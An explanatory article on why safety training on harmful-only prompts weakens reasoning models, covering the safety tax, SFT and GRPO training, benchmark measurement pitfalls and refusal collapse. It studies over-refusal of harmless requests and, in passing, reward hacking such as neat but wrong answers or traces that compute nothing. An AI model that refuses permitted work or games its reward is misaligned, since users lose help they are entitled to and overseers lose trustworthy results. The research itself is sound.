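# How training only on harmful prompts erodes the abilities of reasoning models

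## How reasoning models are trained, and why safety training might harm them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Given an algebra problem, it writes a few hundred or a few thousand words of trial, error and checking (the reasoning trace), then a marker that ends the trace, then a short final answer. Like other chatbots, it also gets safety training so that it refuses some requests. This training is harmful-only when every prompt is a harmful request and developers reward or demonstrate only safe behaviour. Researchers have found that after harmful-only training, reasoning models sometimes think less, refuse harmless questions and score lower on mathematics and science. It is less clear why this happens and whether the lost ability is really gone.

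### Where the long traces come from

OpenAI released the first large reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but published little about how it was made. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. DeepSeek started with an ordinary pretrained model and gave it a fixed instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and checked that the markers were in place. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Training made the better-scoring attempts more likely, and DeepSeek repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps.

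Over that run, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a hard mathematics competition. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although no part of the reward was for length. The model learned to reason at length because doing so led to more right answers, which were rewarded. This gives a first reason to worry about any later training in which longer reasoning doesn't increase the reward.

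A cheaper method is to train a model to imitate traces from another model that already reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls this practice distillation. Developers made many of the smaller open reasoning models this way.

### Why safety training comes afterwards

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages: a little imitation of readable traces, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, more imitation that included ordinary writing tasks, and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the last stage, the safety reward came from a second model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences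 only in the final 400, because Guo and colleagues found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns shortcuts that earn high rewards without doing the task.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the training of reasoning models to two stages, reasoning training and then safety training. It also gives a practical reason for this order. When asked 1,000 harmful questions, the ordinary chat model Qwen-32B-instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on it, gave harmful answers to 60.4%. Reasoning training had undone much of the original model's caution, which then had to be restored. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes the model as losing safety while it gains reasoning ability, then losing some of that ability when its safety is restored.

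The two-stage picture is a simplification, and it is becoming less accurate for the biggest developers. DeepSeek included mathematics problems in R1's last round of training, so R1 did not go through harmful-only training. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training specialist models separately (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then teaching a single student model from all of them. Harmful-only training is better understood as a test case that isolates safety training. It is also roughly what a small team does when it downloads an open reasoning model and fine-tunes it on a safety dataset.

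### One harmful request through both kinds of training

The training data in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) includes a request to learn how to steal people's wallets.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies the response as well as the request. Here the response consists of a trace, which opens by noting that someone has asked how to steal wallets, and an answer that apologises and declines. Training goes through this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and adjusts the model's weights so that each next token becomes more probable. In symbols, with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, SFT maximises

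$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

over $N$ written examples. The model writes nothing of its own during this process. Whatever it picks up about thinking, it picks up from the traces in the examples, and these differ a great deal. Huang and colleagues built one dataset, DirectRefusal, in which harmful questions come with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a flat refusal. They took another from SafeChain, where the traces are long. Even carefully written examples can teach poor habits: the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that human-written responses often leave out reflection and checking.

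Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the request alone. The model writes several responses and a grader scores them. Suppose it writes four to the wallet question:

- a long trace, then a refusal with advice on where to find help with money;
- an empty trace and "I'm sorry";
- a remark that wallets are usually made of leather;
- actual tips for pickpockets.

Kim and colleagues use a moderation service that gives the final answer a harm score between 0 and 1 in each of several categories. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the highest score. If the pickpocket tips' highest score is 0.8, the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2.

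The RL method in most of this research is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced and used for R1. It turns each reward into an advantage, meaning how much better a response did than the others written for the same prompt. Subtract the group's mean reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

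The mean here is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the three safe responses each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the one with tips gets −1.73. GRPO then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each update. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage, so the careful trace, the empty one and the remark about leather all get the same credit. Once all four responses are safe, every reward equals the mean, the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing more from the prompt.

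GRPO's objective also contains a brake. It subtracts a penalty, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

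It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from the sampled ones as $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. If training has made some text four times as likely as it was, $\rho$ is 0.25 and the estimate is about 0.64. The constant $\beta$ sets how much this counts. Both DeepSeek and Kim and colleagues set it to 0.001, a small weight, and DeepSeek also replaced its reference model every 400 steps.

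The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the reference model, but it is computed only on responses to the training prompts. If those prompts are all harmful, a change in how the model handles algebra isn't penalized unless it also changes its responses to harmful prompts. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that because the reference model is the less safe one, the penalty works against the safety training, and they drop it from their method.

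### The prompts and the tests

Harmful prompts ask for something that a model should not provide, such as instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Harmless prompts are ordinary requests that it should answer. Ambiguous prompts, such as "How to blow up a balloon", look harmful but are harmless, so the model should answer them too. Kim and colleagues took their ambiguous prompts from OR-Bench. To build it, researchers had language models write harmful prompts, rewrite them into harmless ones that still sounded toxic, and keep those that a model would probably refuse.

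Six benchmarks do most of the measuring.

- AIME is an American mathematics competition. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use the 2024 edition, which has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves a one-attempt score by more than three points.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, easier on the whole. R1 scored 97.3% on it, which leaves little room for a gain and plenty for a loss.
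- GPQA tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 448 multiple-choice questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives 65% as the score of specialists and 34% as that of skilled outsiders with web access. Many researchers use only the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond.
- MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects and offers ten options per question. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a model needs to reason step by step to do well on it.
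- XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusing of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. It has 450 prompts, 250 of them safe. *XSTest* (2023) puts such refusals down to oversensitivity to particular words.
- StrongREJECT has 313 prompts that a model ought to refuse. Its automatic evaluator, which *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced, scores how much useful harmful information a response gives away.

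### The argument in four premises

Niu and colleagues define the aim of safety training as making the model as safe as possible while letting its general performance fall by no more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Training only on harmful prompts pursues safety but leaves out the limit on performance loss.

1. On a harmful prompt, a bare refusal earns full marks.
2. Training settles on that easy answer, and the model stops reasoning.
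3. The habit spreads to harmless prompts and to mathematics.
4. What spreads is a loss of ability, and not only of its use.

Therefore harmful-only training erodes general reasoning.

The first premise can be checked by looking at the reward, without an experiment. It is plainly true of the reward that Kim and colleagues use for harmful prompts, which gives a refusal, an off-topic remark or a blank answer a score of 1 as long as the markers around the trace are in place. Sun and colleagues, however, also score the trace for an explicit assessment of the request's safety and the answer for constructive advice, so a bare "I'm sorry" falls short. SFT has no reward, so for SFT the premise has to be a claim about the training examples. DirectRefusal's examples fit it by design, but SafeChain's, with their long traces, do not. If a model also loses accuracy after imitating SafeChain's examples,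 the first two premises cannot be the whole explanation.

The reward alone does not support the second premise. In the wallet example, the long trace and the empty one got the same advantage, so something else has to push the model towards the shorter one. Kim and colleagues suggest that one generic refusal may be easier to learn than a response fitted to each prompt. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how training unfolds, and the arithmetic of the reward can't establish it. Their training runs provide relevant evidence. They trained on harmful prompts alone, logging reward and response length, and also did runs in which some of the prompts were harmless, for comparison.

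The third premise combines two claims, that safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests and that it weakens the model's reasoning. These effects can occur separately, since a model could refuse to explain balloons and still do algebra. XSTest measures the refusals, while AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro measure reasoning, and each result has to be compared with the same model's result before safety training. There is also some reason to expect that neither effect will occur. Lambert notes that RL tends to leave a model's other abilities intact. He cites Tülu 3, an open model that kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks even though its RL stage used only mathematics prompts. The parallel is loose, though, because mathematics problems still have to be worked out, so Tülu 3's training kept rewarding reasoning in a way that a safety reward does not.

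Test scores alone cannot show whether the fourth premise is true, because a model that has lost the ability to solve AIME problems and one that has the ability but no longer uses it will both score badly. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene. They can force the model to begin a reasoning trace, change the prompt, or retrain it briefly on a few reasoning examples and see how fast the score recovers. Measuring how far the model has moved from its original weights or outputs also helps, though less directly. If the score recovers with little retraining or prompting, the fourth premise is false, and the argument shows only that safety training suppresses the use of the ability. Users get wrong answers in either case, but the difference matters to the developer, because a suppressed ability needs only a small intervention to restore it, while a lost one may need much of the reasoning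 training again.

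## The safety tax and how it is measured

Testing whether safety training weakens reasoning requires a way to put a number on the loss. Sun and colleagues give an exact definition. Take a collection $\mathcal{D}_r$ of harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics, coding and logic problems, and a grader $R_r$ that scores each response. A model's reasoning performance is its expected score:

$$\mathcal{J}_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_r(x,y)\big]$$

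Here $x$ is a task from $\mathcal{D}_r$ and $y$ is the response that the model with weights $\theta$ writes to it.

With $\theta_0$ for the weights before safety training and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the safety tax is the drop in performance, if there is one:

$$\mathcal{T}_r(\theta;\theta_0) = \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

If accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, the tax is 10 points. If it rises from 60% to 65%, the tax is zero.

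The baseline is always the reasoning model, not the chat model it came from. The formula doesn't include safety. Training that changes nothing has a tax of zero, so a tax figure means little without the safety gain next to it. The tax also depends on which tasks are tested. Sun and colleagues' own method lowered a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model's average score on five tests by only 0.7 points. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the model fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The average largely hides this loss because the other four scores held steady or rose a little.

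Over-refusal is separate from the safety tax. *RealSafe-R1* describes safety training on 15,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and reports that the trained models kept their reasoning ability. But when Sun and colleagues gave RealSafe-R1 three sets of ambiguous prompts, it refused 65% of them on average, against 5% for a DeepSeek model without the extra training. So a model can over-refuse severely and have little or no safety tax. Over-refusal can still be mistaken for a safety tax, because if a model refuses a GPQA question about toxic chemistry, the refusal is scored as a wrong answer.

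Shorter answers count as a safety tax only if accuracy falls. Reasoning traces contain a lot of rechecking, so a model that writes half as much may still get the same problems right. If accuracy does fall, shortening might turn out to be the cause.

### The older alignment tax

The term "safety tax" adapts an older one, "alignment tax", which refers to the finding that a model trained to be safe may be weaker than the raw model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The term "alignment tax" then spread through research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the responses that people prefer.

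In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to be helpful and harmless, and tested it during training on reading comprehension, translation and common-sense questions. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues regard the alignment tax as a form of forgetting, and the best remedy they found was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF.

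An early, more optimistic claim was that the safety tax hardly affects large models. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF lowered their small models' scores on a wide range of tests, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored as well as before or better. This is weak evidence for a general rule. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most work relating safety measures to model size covers only two to five sizes or mixes different model families, and that much of it stops at 70 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues also studied chat models, two years before the first large reasoning models appeared. The ability to reason over thousands of words may well be easier to damage than the ability to answer a short question.

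### The experiment that named the safety tax

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek-32B). They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses for five epochs, or passes through the set. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was $5\times10^{-5}$. For s1.1-32B, a run took ten to fifteen minutes on eight H200 processors.

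They did this once with DirectRefusal and once with a subset of SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal answer follows the same fixed thought, "I should not answer this question!" In the SafeChain subset, one response to a request for classified details of FBI investigations has six paragraphs about the asker's possible motives, the law and the right wording before the refusal.

The table gives the results for s1.1-32B in percent. For the last column, a moderation model counted the harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

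| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain subset | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The safety tax is 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 points with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model worse on all three tests than the chat model had been before it was trained to reason at length. If safety training had only stopped the long traces, the model's score should have been close to the chat model's, around 41%. It was 32.5%, so the training had some further effect. Chat models work through problems in their final answers, and this model may also have stopped doing that, but the scores alone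 aren't enough to tell.

The drop with DirectRefusal is far too big to be chance. The SafeChain result needs more care, because the average gives AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH-500's 500. The model solved 12 AIME problems before the SafeChain training and 9 after it, and those three problems account for nearly half of the 7.1-point drop. It is better to count correct answers across all three benchmarks. The GPQA scores fit the 198-question Diamond set, so there are 728 questions in all, of which the model got 586 right before the training and 548 after. If each answer is an independent draw, chance would typically move that difference by about 14 questions, so the fall of 38 is probably real.

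So the model lost accuracy even when trained to imitate long, careful traces. At least for supervised fine-tuning, the first two premises do not fully explain the loss.

Huang and colleagues tested the other two models on GPQA only. Training on DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-32B's score from 55.6% to 40.4% and LIMO-32B's from 49.5% to 34.8%, and made both models much safer. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-32B lost only one point (two questions). LIMO-32B lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before (30.5%, up from 29.5%). The word "tax" fits this last result poorly, because it suggests that a model becomes safer in exchange for the reasoning it loses.

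### The dispute over SafeChain

A few weeks earlier, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had reported a quite different result. The researchers took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of ordinary requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of refusing), and had DeepSeek's 70B distilled model write five responses to each. They kept only the prompts whose five responses all passed a safety classifier, and picked one response to each at random, which left 40,000 examples. They then fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on these examples and concluded that the training preserved performance on six tests of mathematics and coding. On MATH-500, R1-7B went from 83.4% to 83.6% and R1-8B from 86.6% to 83.2%, while LiveCodeBench scores barely changed.

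Huang and colleagues write that their result contradicts this one. But the two teams did quite different things under the same dataset's name.

- *Prompts.* More than half of the full SafeChain dataset (22,112 of the 40,000 examples) consists of harmless prompts with helpful answers. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 of the plainly harmful ones, so only their training was harmful-only.
- *Learning rate.* Jiang and colleagues used $1\times10^{-5}$, a fifth of Huang and colleagues' rate, and two epochs instead of five. They still went through far more text in total, because their dataset was forty times larger.
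- *Source of the traces.* R1-7B and R1-8B had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and a sibling model wrote the SafeChain responses. The training text was close to what they would have written anyway. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is also why DeepSeek-32B lost so little.

There is some evidence that leaving out harmless examples is not what erodes reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned R1-7B on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts, with and without 100 added harmless examples. Leaving out the harmless examples raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7%, but reasoning scores stayed close to the original model's either way. When they varied the learning rate, reasoning held up at $5\times10^{-6}$ but declined markedly at higher rates, including the $5\times10^{-5}$ that Huang and colleagues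 used.

So harmful-only training with written traces doesn't necessarily weaken a model's reasoning, and a high learning rate can do damage even when the traces are good. Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons only on the 7B model, and neither side repeated the other's experiment with only one setting changed. Still, the learning rate and the source of the text seem to explain more of the disagreement than the lack of harmless prompts does, and both results can be right for the training that produced them.

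### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues conclude from their two datasets that there seems to be an "unavoidable" trade-off between reasoning and safety, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments show only that training on each dataset reduced accuracy somewhat, at one learning rate and with all weights being updated. To call the trade-off unavoidable, they would need a reason why no other dataset or setting could avoid it. LIMO-32B's result also suggests that safety and reasoning don't reliably move in opposite directions.

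Some methods improve safety with little or no loss of reasoning ability. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-32B on responses whose traces check the request against a fixed list of harm categories. The success rate of jailbreaks and direct harmful requests fell from 52.0% to 2.7%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.8%. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) keeps the refusal data but restricts how the weights can change, and reports safety comparable to full fine-tuning, with reasoning close to the original model's.

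Every DirectRefusal example combines a refusal with the same short thought, so a model trained on them learns to refuse and to think briefly at the same time. A falling AIME score can't show which of these two lessons did so much harm.

Separating the effect of brief thinking from the effect of refusal would take at least two more training runs. One would train the model on harmless questions, each followed by a single sentence of thinking and a correct answer, to teach brevity without refusal. The other would use the DirectRefusal questions and refusals, but with longer thinking before each refusal. A third run on unrelated text, with the same learning rate and number of updates, would also help show how much accuracy a model loses from this amount of fine-tuning on anything.

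Training on Jiang and colleagues' comparison dataset was similar to the first of these runs. The dataset had the same 40,000 prompts as SafeChain, but the responses came from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that writes no reasoning trace. More than half of the prompts were harmless, so the models were not trained only to refuse. R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5% and R1-8B's from 40.4% to 17.4%, although training on SafeChain's own responses to those prompts had left both scores largely unchanged. Training on responses without reasoning traces can thus weaken a model's reasoning even when many of the responses are helpful. However, GPT-3.5 also writes in a different style from the models trained on its responses, so the missing traces may not explain the whole drop.

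Zhang and colleagues trained four models on harmful prompts and varied the reasoning trace before the refusal. They used short traces written by GPT-4o, template traces that go through the list of harm categories, or an empty trace followed by one fixed refusal. Every training set also contained 100 harmless examples. The table gives the average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench in percent, with the percentage of successful attacks in brackets.

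| Model | Before | Short trace | Template trace | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 58.4 (63.3) | 59.7 (7.3) | 57.4 (4.0) | 58.4 (63.3) |
| R1-8B | 47.2 (60.0) | 42.8 (6.0) | 45.3 (7.3) | 44.3 (34.7) |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 (60.0) | 77.0 (12.7) | 79.0 (2.7) | 66.8 (1.3) |
| DeepSeek-32B | 73.5 (52.0) | 75.3 (1.3) | 74.8 (2.7) | 54.4 (26.7) |

Short thinking and refusing did little harm here. The big losses, of 13 and 19 points, came when the two larger models imitated empty traces. R1-7B lost nothing with empty traces, but it didn't get safer, so its training may have had little effect. This suggests that a model loses more from learning to skip thinking than from learning to keep it short. DirectRefusal's one fixed sentence is nearly the same as no thinking.

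The losses were in different skills for different models. Qwen3-14B's drop was almost entirely in coding, where it fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its AIME score didn't change. DeepSeek-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 but improved slightly at coding. A general habit of not thinking ought to hurt both math and coding, so differences in how the tests word their prompts or extract answers may have contributed.

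### How a test can inflate or hide a tax

Both scores that make up a safety tax depend on how the test was run, and different teams get very different scores from the same model. Here are three sets of results, in percent, for R1-7B before any safety training.

| Team | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 93.0 | 49.2 | not tested |
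| Sun and colleagues | 92.8 | 56.7 | 89.6 |

HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and the 50-point gap on it is larger than any safety tax in the literature discussed so far. A team that compares its own trained model with another team's baseline could get almost any result. A poor baseline distorts comparisons even within one team. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1-7B's HumanEval score rose from 39.0% to 63.4% after SafeChain training, and to 62.2% after training on GPT-3.5's responses. Safety data of either kind is unlikely to have taught the model that much programming. The original model probably often produced a correct solution in a form that the test couldn't use, and both kinds of training corrected the form.

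Answer extraction can distort the measured safety tax. A benchmark program looks for the answer in an expected place, such as inside a box or after a certain phrase. If safety training makes a model drop the box, the program marks correct answers wrong and the tax looks too large. If safety training teaches a neater format, as may have happened here, the score gained from better formatting can hide a real loss of ability.

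Length caps also distort the comparison. Most tests stop a model after a certain number of tokens, and a trace that hasn't reached an answer scores zero. Suppose a model could solve 80% of the problems with unlimited space, but the cap cuts off a quarter of its traces, affecting right and wrong answers equally often. It scores 60%. If safety training then shortens its traces so that none hits the cap, but lowers its real accuracy to 65%, its score rises by 5 points even though its accuracy fell by 15. Training that makes traces longer can cause the opposite error, a measured tax that would disappear with a higher cap.

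The tests by Xie and colleagues, which allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, may be an example of this. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, while the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%. It seems at least as likely that many traces ran out of tokens as that reasoning training really halved the model's score on a test that rewards step-by-step reasoning.

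Small tests also make the scores noisy. On a 30-problem test, a model that solves about half the problems has a standard error of about nine points in a single attempt, so two runs of an unchanged model can easily differ by ten. In Jiang and colleagues' results, R1-8B rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME after SafeChain training, or from 5 problems to 13. Zhang and colleagues tested the original model four times and got an average of 39.2%, which suggests that the low first score was an anomaly and that the training had little effect. Repeating the test reduces the noise, but the score still depends on only 30 problems. After training on five kinds of trace, DeepSeek-32B's four-run AIME averages ranged from 68.3% to 76.7%, on both sides of the original 71.7%, and it would be unwise to rank the traces by these scores.

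Because the tax counts a rise as zero, chance gains don't cancel out chance losses. If safety training had no effect and the measured difference varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average tax over many such studies would be about 2 points. Small reported taxes are therefore somewhat suspect. It is more informative to report the signed change, along with how many responses were refusals, hit the cap or had no readable answer.

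### Other model sizes

The large drop from DirectRefusal is not in doubt, and it also occurs in models smaller than 32B. Xie and colleagues, a team that includes Huang, saw s1.1-7B's average fall from 57.8% to 18.5% with the same dataset. Most other methods lower scores much less. Sun and colleagues applied several of them to DeepSeek's distilled models at three sizes and averaged the scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The safety taxes below, in points, are calculated from those scores.

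| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (fine-tuning on safety traces) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Alpha-Align (RL) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| GRPO with a single safe-or-unsafe reward | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Kim and colleagues' method (RL) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues' own) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The GRPO row is useful because Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and left open whether their finding applies to reinforcement learning. In this test, training with a reward based only on safety lowered scores by one to four points, which is close to the range where noise becomes a concern.

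These results give little support to the old claim that larger models lose less. The tax from STAR-1 and Alpha-Align grows with size, while the tax from GRPO is highest for the middle model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, empty traces also hurt the 14B and 32B models far more than the 7B and 8B ones. But three or four sizes are too few to establish that larger models lose more, and the smallest models have less reasoning ability to lose. The only result for a much larger model comes from Sun and colleagues, who also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning, so a loss that would show up on AIME could easily be missed.

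## Why a safety reward alone teaches short refusals

The largest losses of ability in the last section came from imitation, where the written examples determine how much thinking the model is trained on. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so if it ends up refusing without thinking, the reward and the update rule must have caused that. The first two premises of the argument are about how this could happen.

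### Reward hacking, mode collapse and refusal collapse

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several forms it takes in reasoning models, including neatly formatted responses with wrong answers and long, impressive-looking traces that compute nothing. So reward hacking can make responses longer as well as shorter.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes mode collapse as the tendency to concentrate on a single solution. That solution may be correct, as when a model always proves a theorem in the same valid way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if one response has the highest reward, the model that maximises expected reward in RL puts all its probability on that response. Reward hacking can make the collapse worse, but a perfectly specified reward can also cause it.

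Refusal collapse is narrower than reward hacking or mode collapse. The model's responses shrink to one short, nearly fixed refusal. In RL this usually involves both reward hacking and mode collapse, because the developer wanted a judgement about each request and got nearly the same refusal every time. Supervised fine-tuning on DirectRefusal involves no reward hacking, because there is no reward and the model is imitating its examples.

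*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal collapse, in which a model words its refusals the same way, in two ordinary chat models. It compared the first five words of their responses to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses to the ordinary requests and more than 20% of responses to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Both models still gave varied answers to the ordinary requests, so refusal collapse can occur without over-refusal.

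### Eight answers to one harmful prompt

Kim and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt. The table below shows how the model might answer the question about stealing wallets. The last column is needed only for the later discussion of length.

| Response | How many | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace, bare refusal | 2 | 20 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.029 |
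| Long trace, refusal | 4 | 400 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.0014 |
| Long trace, tips for pickpockets | 2 | 400 | 0.2 | −1.73 | −0.0043 |

The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.35, the same as in the earlier group of four. A bare refusal again earns the same reward as a reasoned one, so the reward doesn't push the model towards shorter thinking.

But the model starts either a long trace or a bare refusal before the outcome of the response is determined, and the two options have different average advantages. The bare refusals average +0.58. The six responses with long traces include the two unsafe ones, so they average (4 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73)/6, or about −0.19. Bare refusals do better because they are never unsafe, while a model that works through a harmful request sometimes ends up helping. The update therefore makes long traces less likely overall and immediate refusal more likely.

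Some evidence suggests that thinking carries this risk. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without thinking. On harmful prompts about deception, the model scored 0.71 for safety with thinking and 0.90 without. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and found that their final answers tended to be less safe when their reasoning traces were more harmful.

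This pressure lasts only while some of the reasoned responses are unsafe. If one response in eight is unsafe, each safe one still gets an advantage of +0.38. Once all eight are safe, every advantage is zero, so the reward stops shortening the traces but doesn't make them longer again.

Only the KL penalty remains. The reference model still writes long traces, so in principle the penalty could restore them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case, using 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. But at Kim and colleagues' setting of 0.001, the penalty is weak and may not even favour longer responses. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on unsolvable problems also left only the KL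 penalty, and the minimum response length collapsed.

Even if several answers earned exactly the same reward, training wouldn't preserve variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simplified model that picks from a fixed list of answers, several of them equally good and one bad. Under GRPO with no KL penalty and small enough updates, the probability of one answer tends to 1. An answer that happens to be common appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it even more common. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also reports that diversity keeps declining without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it if the original model is reasonably capable.

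The theorem does not determine which of the good answers becomes dominant. That depends on how common each one was at the start and on anything that biases the updates, including the unsafe outcomes that thinking occasionally produces and GRPO's formula itself.

### How dividing by length favours short answers

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out. Without the limit on update size and the KL penalty, it maximises

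$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\left(w_{i,1}+w_{i,2}+\dots+w_{i,L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the current weights divided by the probability under the weights used to sample it. Each token's share is therefore $A_i/L_i$, shown in the last column of the table above. The share for a token in the 20-token refusal is twenty times that for a token in the 400-token refusal.

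The difference matters most at the start of a response, where the model either closes the trace at once or begins to think. Let $p$ be the probability that it closes the trace at once, and suppose that both kinds of response are safe and have the same advantage $A$. The expected push towards closing the trace is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,A\left(\frac{1}{L_{\text{short}}}-\frac{1}{L_{\text{long}}}\right)$$

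This is always positive when the advantage is positive. If GRPO did not divide by length, both fractions would be 1 and the push toward short refusals would disappear.

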